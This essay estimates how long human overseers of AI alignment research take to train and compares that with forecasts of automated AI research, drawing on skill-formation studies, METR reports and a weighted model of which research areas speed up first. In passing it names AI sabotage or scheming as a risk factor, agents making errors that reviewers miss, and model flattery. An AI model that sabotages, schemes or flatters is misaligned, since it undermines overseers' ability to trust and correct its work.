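Suppose a trainee needs 15 verdicts before she can run a research project without supervision, and she gets one verdict from each four-month project. At three verdicts a year, she needs 15 ÷ 3 = 5 years. This matches Wentworth's figure, but the match isn't evidence for either estimate, because the 15 is made up and nobody knows how many verdicts a person needs. She would need under three years if 8 verdicts were enough and ten years if it took 30. The formula is useful for showing what a training programme can change.

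### What the formula leaves out

Mentors are the most important omission. Olah suggests that a trainee list research ideas, have a mentor she respects rate each one from 1 to 10, and then discuss the ratings she still disagrees with after some thought. A rating is a worse guide than a finished project, but she can get one in minutes. Suppose she gets 50 ratings a year and learns a twentieth as much from each as from a finished project. The ratings add the equivalent of 2.5 verdicts a year to her three, and her five years fall to about 2.7. The weight of one twentieth is also invented, but the example shows how Wentworth could be right that good teaching saves years, and how a shortage of mentors could lengthen training.

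The weight drops toward zero if the mentor's errors are systematic, because more ratings repeat the same mistake. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, told Olah that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas people had called useless. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since many people ignore their mentors and are wrong, and nobody asks them for advice.

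A trainee can also learn from other people's results. Olah estimates that somebody who takes brainstorming seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries. Other researchers will eventually test some of the ideas she doesn't try, and she can compare their results with what she expected. Nanda recommends a similar exercise with published papers, in which the reader predicts the methods and results before looking at them. This exercise teaches her less about failure, since researchers publish mostly what worked.

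The number of verdicts a trainee overseer needs depends on her talent and on the effort she puts into each one. Nanda asks his students to write down predictions before an experiment and to work out afterwards whether a bad outcome came from bad luck, poor execution or a poor decision. Without that step she learns little from a failed project, because any of the three could explain it.

The formula also leaves out delay. A researcher may not learn whether a project's result holds up, or whether anyone can use it, until six months after she finishes. If she starts other projects in the meantime, she still gets three verdicts a year, but the last one arrives six months later, so her training takes five and a half years instead of five. That delay is minor over five years, but it matters more if projects get much shorter.

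### How AI agents could shorten training

If an AI agent writes the code and runs the experiments, a four-month project might take one month. The trainee would then get twelve verdicts a year instead of three, and her training time would fall from 5 years to 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25 years, or 1.75 years with a six-month delay on the last verdict. Either figure would change the case for training overseers, so it matters whether the assumptions behind it are true.

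One assumption is that the trainee still makes the decisions. If the agent picks the question and designs the experiment, she learns mainly about the agent's taste from the outcome. She can still learn something about her own by writing down what she would have done and what she expects to happen, as Nanda advises people to do before asking a mentor. This takes discipline, and an impatient manager might think it wastes time when the agent has already started.

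The verdicts a trainee learns from also have to be correct. In Anthropic's experiment on training a strong model with a weak one, a trainee who looked only at the score on small models would have concluded that the agents' best method was excellent, though in practice it was not.

It is possible to put a rough price on bad verdicts. On a question that could go either way, a verdict that is always right carries one bit of information, and a verdict that is right with probability p carries

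1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For p = 0.5 this comes to zero, because the verdict is no better than a coin toss. For p = 0.8 it comes to about 0.28. Twelve verdicts a year that are right 80% of the time therefore carry as much information as 3.3 perfect ones, and the trainee in the example needs about four and a half years, hardly less than she needed without agents. If the quick verdicts were right less than about 79% of the time, she would learn faster from the slow ones.

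That calculation is too harsh on agents because it treats the old, slow verdicts as perfect, which they never were. But it also assumes that the errors are random, which makes agents look better than they should. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that remain in agents' work to be the ones reviewers miss. A trainee who sees only those errors will learn to approve them.

### Nanda's case for learning with language models

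Nanda told 80,000 Hours that junior people can get up to speed "so much" faster with language models than they could four years earlier, when the tools were much less useful. He thinks anyone entering a field without using them is making a mistake, because they are very good at lowering the barriers to entry. They can explain a paper, review the literature or tell a beginner what her plan is missing. At the time of the interview, he considered them good at junior-level work and quite bad at expert-level work.

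His evidence comes from his own experience and his students', and it concerns the start of training. If a newcomer spends two months on the basics and small projects, halving that time saves one month, which is less than 2% of five years. Language models can make it far easier to get started and still barely shorten the time it takes to train an independent researcher, unless they also help with the slow part.

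Nanda says people learning to code should write the code themselves and use a language model only as a tutor, since otherwise they won't understand the code. He also thinks people use the models too passively. Readers who ask for a summary of a paper can't tell whether they have understood it, so he suggests they ask for questions to answer, or summarize the paper themselves and ask for criticism. Models tend to flatter, so he presents the summary as someone else's work and asks for a brutal assessment.

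### Experiments on learning with AI

Recent experiments mostly support that condition. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less from an unfamiliar task when they use AI to get through it. The 52 participants had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. After a warm-up exercise without AI, they had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half could use a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took the same quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts, skills the researchers thought people would need to supervise code written by AI.

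The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15% rather than the 17% it reports, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, yet their group still learned more.

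The gap was widest on the debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Debugging is also the part of the quiz closest to the job of an overseer, who has to notice that something is wrong and work out why.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted participants who used AI by how they used it. Some had the assistant do all the coding, some were doing this by the second task, and some repeatedly had it fix or check their code. These twelve averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another twelve asked only about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or generated the code first and then questioned the assistant until they understood it. They averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI.

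The experiment doesn't establish that thoughtful use of AI is harmless, because participants chose how to use it. People who ask about concepts may be the ones who would have scored well anyway, and each usage pattern contained only two to seven people. The quiz came right after the task, so it didn't measure what participants remembered a month later. Learning one library in an hour is also very different from learning to judge research. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that need less prompting to reduce learning more. The experiment probably understates that risk, because a chat assistant at least makes people think about what to ask.

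A ban on AI during training may be hard to enforce. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it. In the second, 25% still did after an explicit warning. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and check the recordings.

Other trials found similar effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several, including a set with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate work but then lowered their performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. Most of the decline was among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In another trial, with 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a smaller gap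 in logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. As in the comparison of solutions and hints, however, participants had chosen for themselves how to use AI.

Two studies found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a test than students who couldn't, and they kept some of that advantage a week later. One study session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and AI added roughly another quarter of that. The researchers note that students with AI may have been more likely to break the rules on the first test. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) compared 36 students who practised with an AI tool and 16 who didn't. The AI group scored 67.6%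 on their business plans and the other group 60.5%, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

In the business study, people used the AI to practise the skill they were trying to learn, whereas in Shen and Tamkin's trial it could do the task for them. That difference may explain much of the disagreement between the studies, and it suggests a way to train overseers with AI. A programme could have a model write research reports containing errors that the teachers already know about, and trainees could find out within minutes whether they had caught them. They would get frequent, accurate feedback, at least on the kinds of error the teachers thought to include. Nobody appears to have tested whether this training improves judgment on real research.

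People may also lose skills they already have. In a study of several medical centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites this result as observational, and other changes at the centres may have contributed to the drop. The paper also notes that the short trials of AI and learning don't establish a lasting loss of skill. It describes a four-week study in which people's accuracy improved while an AI was helping them but did not detectably improve when they worked without it.

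Training an overseer takes years, and very little of this research lasts that long. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closer than most, using several years of records of people's practice. It found that practice styles differ between cohorts in a way that is consistent with AI use, but it couldn't show that AI caused the difference.

So a trainee needs more than speed to finish in 1.25 years. Olah warns that people need theoretical knowledge and some hands-on experience to develop research taste. A trainee who delegates every experiment from her first week might learn whether twelve projects a year succeeded without knowing enough to say why any of them failed. She would probably do better to write and debug her own experiments at first, which takes a couple of months on Nanda's schedule, and then hand the execution to agents while she keeps making the decisions.

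## When AI systems are forecast to do alignment research

Training an overseer takes years, so the value of that training depends on how soon AI takes over the overseer's work. Forecasters have published many dates for automated AI research, but these refer to different milestones, and AI could reach several of them while people still do all the judging.

### What each milestone would mean for overseers

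The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses the term "automated coder" for AI that can do all of an AI developer's coding work. Coding is only part of AI research, which OpenAI, following a classification by the research group Epoch AI, divides into deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating them. An automated coder would do most of the work of building code and datasets and some of the work of running experiments. People would still interpret the results and choose what to build, and each overseer would have more results to judge.

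OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building one. Somebody must first turn a vague worry into a well-defined task, and Africa expects AI to be slow to learn that part of alignment work. OpenAI wrote in the same post that people still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

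OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This goal is the most relevant to alignment, because OpenAI says such a system could also work as a safety or alignment researcher. But OpenAI describes it as working under human supervision, so the company could meet its target on time and still need overseers.

The fourth milestone is general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, defines it as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Alignment research is such an occupation, so this AI would be better at judging alignment research than most of the people who now judge it. It might still fall short of the best senior researchers.

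All four milestones concern what AI can do. None of them is a forecast of the hand-off date, which also depends on trust.

### How much research OpenAI's agents do alone

OpenAI has published more detail than other developers about how its researchers use AI. In its November 2026 update, OpenAI estimated that agents working without human help completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks in October, up from 13% in March. The rate for two- to four-hour tasks only doubled, to 46%.

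The type of task matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian article on the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agents successfully answered 72% of technical questions but completed only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

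The 29% matters for alignment because safety tests need such environments, and someone has to notice when an agent builds a bad one. The 58% for analysis is more encouraging, since overseers also spend much of their time interpreting results.

However, these rates probably leave out much of the work that is hardest to judge. OpenAI said in September that an AI classifier had decided whether each task succeeded, and that the company had excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It has since changed this method. But any method that needs a clear outcome will count few fuzzy tasks, and agents may do much worse on those. OpenAI also reported in September that over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

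OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. In a hypothetical example, agents complete 40% of easy tasks and 6% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 23%. If they learn what agents are good at and make 80% of the delegated tasks easy, the rate rises to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 6%, or about 33%, although the agents haven't improved. Changes in delegation could also make the measured improvement too small, because OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level work over time.

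Taken at face value, OpenAI's own figures suggest that its March 2028 target is not absurd. The odds of success on four- to eight-hour tasks (successes divided by failures) rose about 3.6-fold in seven months, from 0.15 to 0.54. If the odds kept multiplying at that rate, agents would complete 90% of these tasks after another 15 months, in early 2028. But two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, and completing a day's work reliably is much easier than running a research project.

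### Who has the ideas

Agents have started to contribute ideas in at least one area, pretraining, which is the first and longest stage of a model's training. Pretraining researchers credited people with every main idea for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 18, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, according to Infobae. Another said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety still named no ideas from agents.

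OpenAI's researchers think people remain better at judging ideas, though at least one doubts this will last. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that people have to review closely before using it at scale.

The same researchers value the agents highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff for three months to keep the agents. Both polls asked about hypothetical choices, and people may value an agent for doing work they already know how to check.

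GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally after rating it "High" for AI self-improvement, as the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the tests behind the rating, a model has to find out why a research experiment failed, write faster code for a chip, train a small language model in less time, improve a trained model on a given task, and compete on machine learning problems. Each test has an answer or score that somebody can check, so the rating is good evidence about the model's engineering ability but poor evidence about whether it could judge a safety assessment.

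### What METR found at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. People were involved in all of the measured work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and OpenAI's figures are self-reported too. The two companies' percentages are not comparable, because OpenAI counts successful tasks and Anthropic estimates shares of its work.

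METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only substantial outside check so far. A small team reviewed internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

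Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate of 1.9 varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. That conflicts with METR's estimate of AI's share, though not necessarily with its claim about training compute, since companies also spend money on staff and experiments. METR adds that much of the evidence it found most informative had more than one plausible interpretation, and that Anthropic redacted most of this evidence, so outsiders cannot check it.

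The index is also a poor guide to alignment work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index measures easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

Staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assistance and that AI has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a similar summary in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone, although the pace could increase further. A company can double its speed while people still make the central decisions, but those people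 then have less time for each decision.

A smaller experiment supports the idea that better assistants speed up well-specified work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task with an obvious measure of success, so an overseer can't assume a similar gain when judging ambiguous results.

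Companies may also understate their progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Forecast dates from 2027 to 2050

The earliest dates come from extrapolating these companies' own data. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's ratings and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz cites the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors.

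OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers discusses a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The magazine Exame reported on the paper in an article titled *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*.

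The AI Futures Project has revised its views since publishing *AI 2027*. A forum post on automated alignment research cites one of the project's older forecasts, that a superhuman coder or researcher could make algorithmic progress ten times as fast in December 2031. That date may not match the project's current view. Ramez Naam, a writer who doubts the fast forecasts, says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that recent updates by the project's leaders still point to runaway progress fairly soon.

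The latest dates are for general AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. An expert who held both median views would give about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of general AI by 2050, so they would put the date when it becomes more likely than not after 2050.

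| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research, then automates nearly all of it | Mid-2027, then end of 2027 | Extends Anthropic's ratings of its own work |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target for a system under human supervision |
| More than 20 researchers | AI automates research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | Some tentative extrapolations |
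| AI Futures Project | Algorithmic progress ten times as fast | December 2031 | An older forecast |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | General AI | 2047 | If it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | General AI | 2050 | If it arrives before 2100 |

### Why the dates differ by decades

Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from their different milestones. AI can automate machine learning projects without matching good professionals in every office job, and the institute's definition is met only when AI matches them in the hardest one. A forecaster could expect automated AI research in 2028 and general AI in the 2040s without contradiction, but she would have to explain why thousands of automated researchers took so long to develop the remaining abilities.

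Forecasters also disagree about whether benchmarks reflect real work. Naam compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time on benchmarks with the length it completes at that rate in real work at AI companies. The real-work figure is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

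His figure is only 16 minutes because he requires agents to succeed 80% of the time. They complete nearly half of all two- to four-hour tasks, but the 80% threshold is more useful to an overseer. If agents fail on half of their tasks and she can't tell which half, she has to check everything.

A 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, would matter less if real-world ability grew as quickly as benchmark scores. At the 129 days per doubling that Africa used, AI would close the gap in about 21 months. At one doubling a year, it would take five years. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. His evidence covers only a few months at one company, but it concerns real-world ability rather than benchmark scores.

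METR has similar concerns about measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The other big disagreement is about whether AI speeds up its own development enough to matter. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were closer to 1.3 or 3 times than to 2. If the speed-up stayed constant, a milestone ten years away at the 2024 pace would be 7.7 years away at 1.3 times that pace, 5 at twice and 3.3 at three times. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident. Forecasters who expect the speed-up to keep growing will get earlier dates than these, and those who expect computing power or data to run short will get later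 ones.

Past forecasts have been both too low and too high. In an earlier survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would be three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Those numbers look low now that METR has found roughly a doubling in speed at one company in 2026, though the two measures may not match exactly. But *AI 2027* projected that by now AI would be completing tasks that take people months, and Naam estimates that it overstated the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the speed-up METR measured is several months ahead of that scenario. Both can be right, because agents that still need people can speed up a company's work a lot.

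### Why alignment may come later than other AI research

Forecasts for automated AI research in general could be too early for alignment. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* asks in what order different fields would reach ten times today's rate of progress. If AI accelerates capabilities research in 2030 and alignment in 2032, companies get two years of much stronger models before safety research catches up. If the order is reversed, researchers may solve important safety problems before they need the solutions. The post predicts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up first.

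The author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means that a factor makes the area easier to speed up. Each area's score is the weighted average

score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ sum of weights

and the weights add up to 8.6. Alignment theory scored 4.04, the lowest of the ten. The safety areas averaged 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. The table gives the ratings for alignment theory and the averages for the two groups. The last column multiplies the difference between the groups by the factor's weight, and a positive number favours capabilities.

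| Factor | Weight | Alignment theory | Safety average | Capabilities average | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 2.12 | 5.52 | 5.57 | 0.05 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 1.50 | 4.94 | 7.09 | 3.23 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 6.80 | 0.71 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 1.38 | 3.43 | 7.50 | 10.18 |
| Limited by labour more than compute | 2.5 | 10.00 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −9.06 |
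| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 8.60 | 2.96 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 1.88 | 3.95 | 9.13 | 2.59 |

The differences add up to 10.66, and dividing by 8.6 gives the 1.24-point gap between the averages. Without the clear feedback factor, the gap shrinks to 0.08, effectively a tie. So the forecast depends mainly on the claim that capabilities researchers can more easily tell whether they are making progress. The August experiment on ten alignment failures supports that claim indirectly, since agents did well once researchers had supplied good benchmarks.

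Compute, by contrast, favors the safety areas. An extra automated researcher helps less in a field that is short of computing power, and alignment theory needs very little of it. Alignment theory's rating of 10 on this factor accounts for 72% of its weighted total. The factor's weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for the safety areas to match capabilities.

That dependence on one rating shows a weakness in the method. Averaging lets a very good rating compensate for a very bad one, so plentiful labour partly offsets not knowing whether the work is good. A weighted geometric mean penalises low ratings more, and using it puts alignment theory further behind training efficiency, a capabilities area with high ratings throughout. Alignment theory drops from 4.04 to 2.67, while training efficiency drops only from 7.09 to 6.89.

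The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights. The ratings are averages of judgments by the author, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with the author's counting for more. The method ignores how easily researchers can split up the work, and a big improvement in AI could speed up every field at almost the same time. Most importantly, the scores rank areas but don't give a delay in years, so we can't tell from 4.04 and 7.09 whether alignment theory will lag by six months or ten years.

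A commenter objected that the ranking reflects today's AI. Capabilities researchers ultimately have to test models on hard tasks to see whether they have become more capable. Once models succeed at most tasks that take a week, those tests become very slow, and researchers have to speed them up or find a quicker substitute. Many areas of alignment research could still use tasks that take minutes or hours, so they might keep their quick feedback while capabilities research lost its own. The commenter made an exception for training efficiency, where researchers try to produce a model of the same ability with fewer resources.

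The objection is serious because slow tests make feedback less clear as well as making tasks longer. Even if all five capabilities areas got the worst possible rating for task length, 1, they would still lead the safety areas by about 0.7 points. For the safety areas to catch up, the capabilities areas' average rating for clear feedback would also have to fall from 7.50 to about 5.1. That could happen if quicker substitutes for slow tests turn out to be misleading, but companies have strong incentives to find good ones.

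The same commenter thought the forecast should treat sabotage as two separate cases, because AI systems might not be scheming. The author agreed that a more sophisticated model would do this, but found that removing the factor doesn't change the order.

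## Comparing training time with the forecasts

Some combinations of training time and forecast date leave a trainee decades of work as an overseer, and others leave her none.

### How many useful years a trainee gets

Suppose a trainee starts on date s and needs L years to reach a stated level of skill, so that she becomes competent at s + L. If J is the hand-off date, then

useful years = max(0, J − s − L)

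The result is zero if hand-off comes before she finishes.

The table below assumes a start in January 2027. Someone who can already program should be able to learn to check specified execution in half a year. Two and five years are both within the range for training a researcher to run a project without supervision. The hand-off dates are illustrative, and the weights are invented. March 2028 is OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, January 2050 is roughly when the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects general AI, and mid-2030 lies between them.

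| Hand-off date | Weight | Half a year of training | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 40% | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-2030 | 40% | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| January 2050 | 20% | 22.5 | 21 | 18 |
| Weighted average | | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

The average of 3.6 useful years that makes five years of training look reasonable comes entirely from the 2050 case. In the other 80% of cases, the trainee finishes after hand-off and never works as an overseer. The 2050 case also accounts for 88% of the average for two years of training and 75% for half a year. If its weight fell to 10% and the other cases split the rest evenly, the five-year average would halve to 1.8 years.

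The table also counts every useful year equally, although an overseer with five years of training can judge work that a beginner can't. On the averages, five years of training beats half a year if it makes her more than 1.7 times as valuable per year (6.0 ÷ 3.6), and two years beats half a year if it makes her more than 1.24 times as valuable. Both thresholds are low, since a beginner can't judge open-ended research at all. But in the two likelier cases, extra skill doesn't help the five-year trainee, because she has no useful years.

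Trainees can start work at one skill level in the table and keep training for a higher one. Someone who can check specified work after six months can do that job while she learns to judge harder work, so she gives up less by aiming for the higher level than the table suggests.

### How long a shortfall lasts

Let R be the shortfall date, when AI first produces more work than the existing overseers can oversee. If enough people start training at date s and training takes time L, the shortfall ends at s + L, unless hand-off ends it first.

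Suppose training starts in January 2027, R is January 2028, and hand-off comes in mid-2030. Trainees who need half a year are ready in July 2027, before the shortfall begins. Those who need two years are ready in January 2029, so the shortfall lasts a year. Those who need five years are ready in 2032, after the shortfall has run its full two and a half years.

The date when overseers fall short differs for each kind of work. AI already carries out many well-specified tasks, but overseers for that work can be trained quickly. AI will probably take longer to produce large numbers of strategic assessments, but overseers for those take the longest to train, so it isn't obvious which shortfall will be worse.

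Starting training a year earlier reduces a shortfall as much as shortening the training by a year. Nobody yet knows how to reliably cut a year from research training, so starting early is the safer option.

### Why hand-off probably comes later than these dates

Recent forecasts make March 2028 look late for automated research. After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had earlier given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 not far below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) finds a consensus, even among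 people who worry most about AI, that extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Lifland and colleagues define the forecast milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. This differs from hand-off, because a real company can keep both, and one that would prefer AI alone to people alone might still do better with people checking the AI. If hand-off came at the end of 2027, half a year of training would yield half a year of useful work, and longer training would yield none.

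The automated coder milestone is defined the same way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), it is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was mid-2028. Neither definition mentions trust, so a company could pass both milestones with systems that share an undiscovered blind spot.

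The gap between automated research and trusted judgment is unknown. If it were three years, and every date in the table moved three years later, a trainee with two years of training would get 2.2 useful years even in the earliest case. A trainee with five years of training would still get none in the earliest case, but would get 1.5 in the middle case. The averages would rise to 9.0, 7.5 and 4.8. On Naam's view, automated research itself may also arrive later than these forecasters expect, because AI's real-world performance lags its benchmark scores.

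For the trainee, though, the job ends when the developer stops paying people to judge, and that could be well before hand-off is justified.

### If the years close to automation matter more

The formula gives a year of judging in 2031 the same weight as one in 2049, even if people hand over control in 2050. That seems wrong if the judgments that matter most come shortly before the hand-off.

One crude correction counts only the last three years before hand-off. In the 2050 case, every trainee gets three useful years whatever her training time, so the most skilled is worth the most. The earlier cases don't change. The average number of useful years drops to 2.1 for half a year of training, 1.2 for two years and 0.6 for five. A five-year trainee now has to be 3.4 times as valuable per year as a half-year trainee to be worth more on average, twice the ratio needed without the correction. The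 correction favours short training because it reduces the weight of the long case.

Trevor Levin works through a similar example in the newsletter Multiplier. He considers a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028 and makes its holder 40% more effective each year until 2036, after which it makes no difference. His answer changes each time he refines the calculation.

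| What Levin counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Years until a median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033 | A tie: 7 years without the degree, 5 × 1.4 = 7 with it |
| Years across a distribution of dates | The degree barely wins |
| When the most important decisions about AI get made | The degree wins more clearly |
| The same, adjusted for how much one person can affect them | The degree loses |

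Levin's third row uses rough estimates that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed, with 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. A person without the degree catches the first 60% of that importance, while a person with it misses the first 15% and gets 1.4 × 45% = 63%. In the last row, Levin counts work before 2029 three times as heavily, because few people are working on the problem now and it is easier to tell which companies and techniques will matter.

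Levin warns that the factor of three may be totally wrong, since it comes from a survey question about something slightly different. But a much smaller factor would still make the degree the worse choice. Work before 2029 only has to count for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years, because 15 × 1.2 = 18, the whole gain from the 40% boost (0.4 × 45).

The size of the boost from training matters just as much. Two years of research training might raise an overseer's effectiveness by far more than 40%, since she may be unable to judge open-ended work without it. Even with Levin's factor of three, training that doubled her effectiveness would break even.

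*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, questions whether short timelines always deserve extra weight, since longer ones give a field time to grow and to understand its problem better. The paper still finds it plausible that researchers who can do useful work right away should focus on the shorter end of a two- to ten-year range. The argument for acting now applies less to a newcomer than to the people who could teach her, because the work she gives up by training is a beginner's work.

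### Planning by a median date

The median of the invented distribution is mid-2030. Planning by that date alone would make five years of training look worthless, but averaging over the whole distribution gives an expected 3.6 useful years from the training.

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, warned against using the median forecast. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they gave a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029 and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. If work after AGI is worthless, as Lawsen assumed for the sake of argument, a person who delayed her career by six years would keep 41 ÷ 91 = 45% of its value. The delay would therefore be worth it if it more than doubled her impact. Lawsen thought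 the distribution should be even flatter, because nobody can forecast AGI well.

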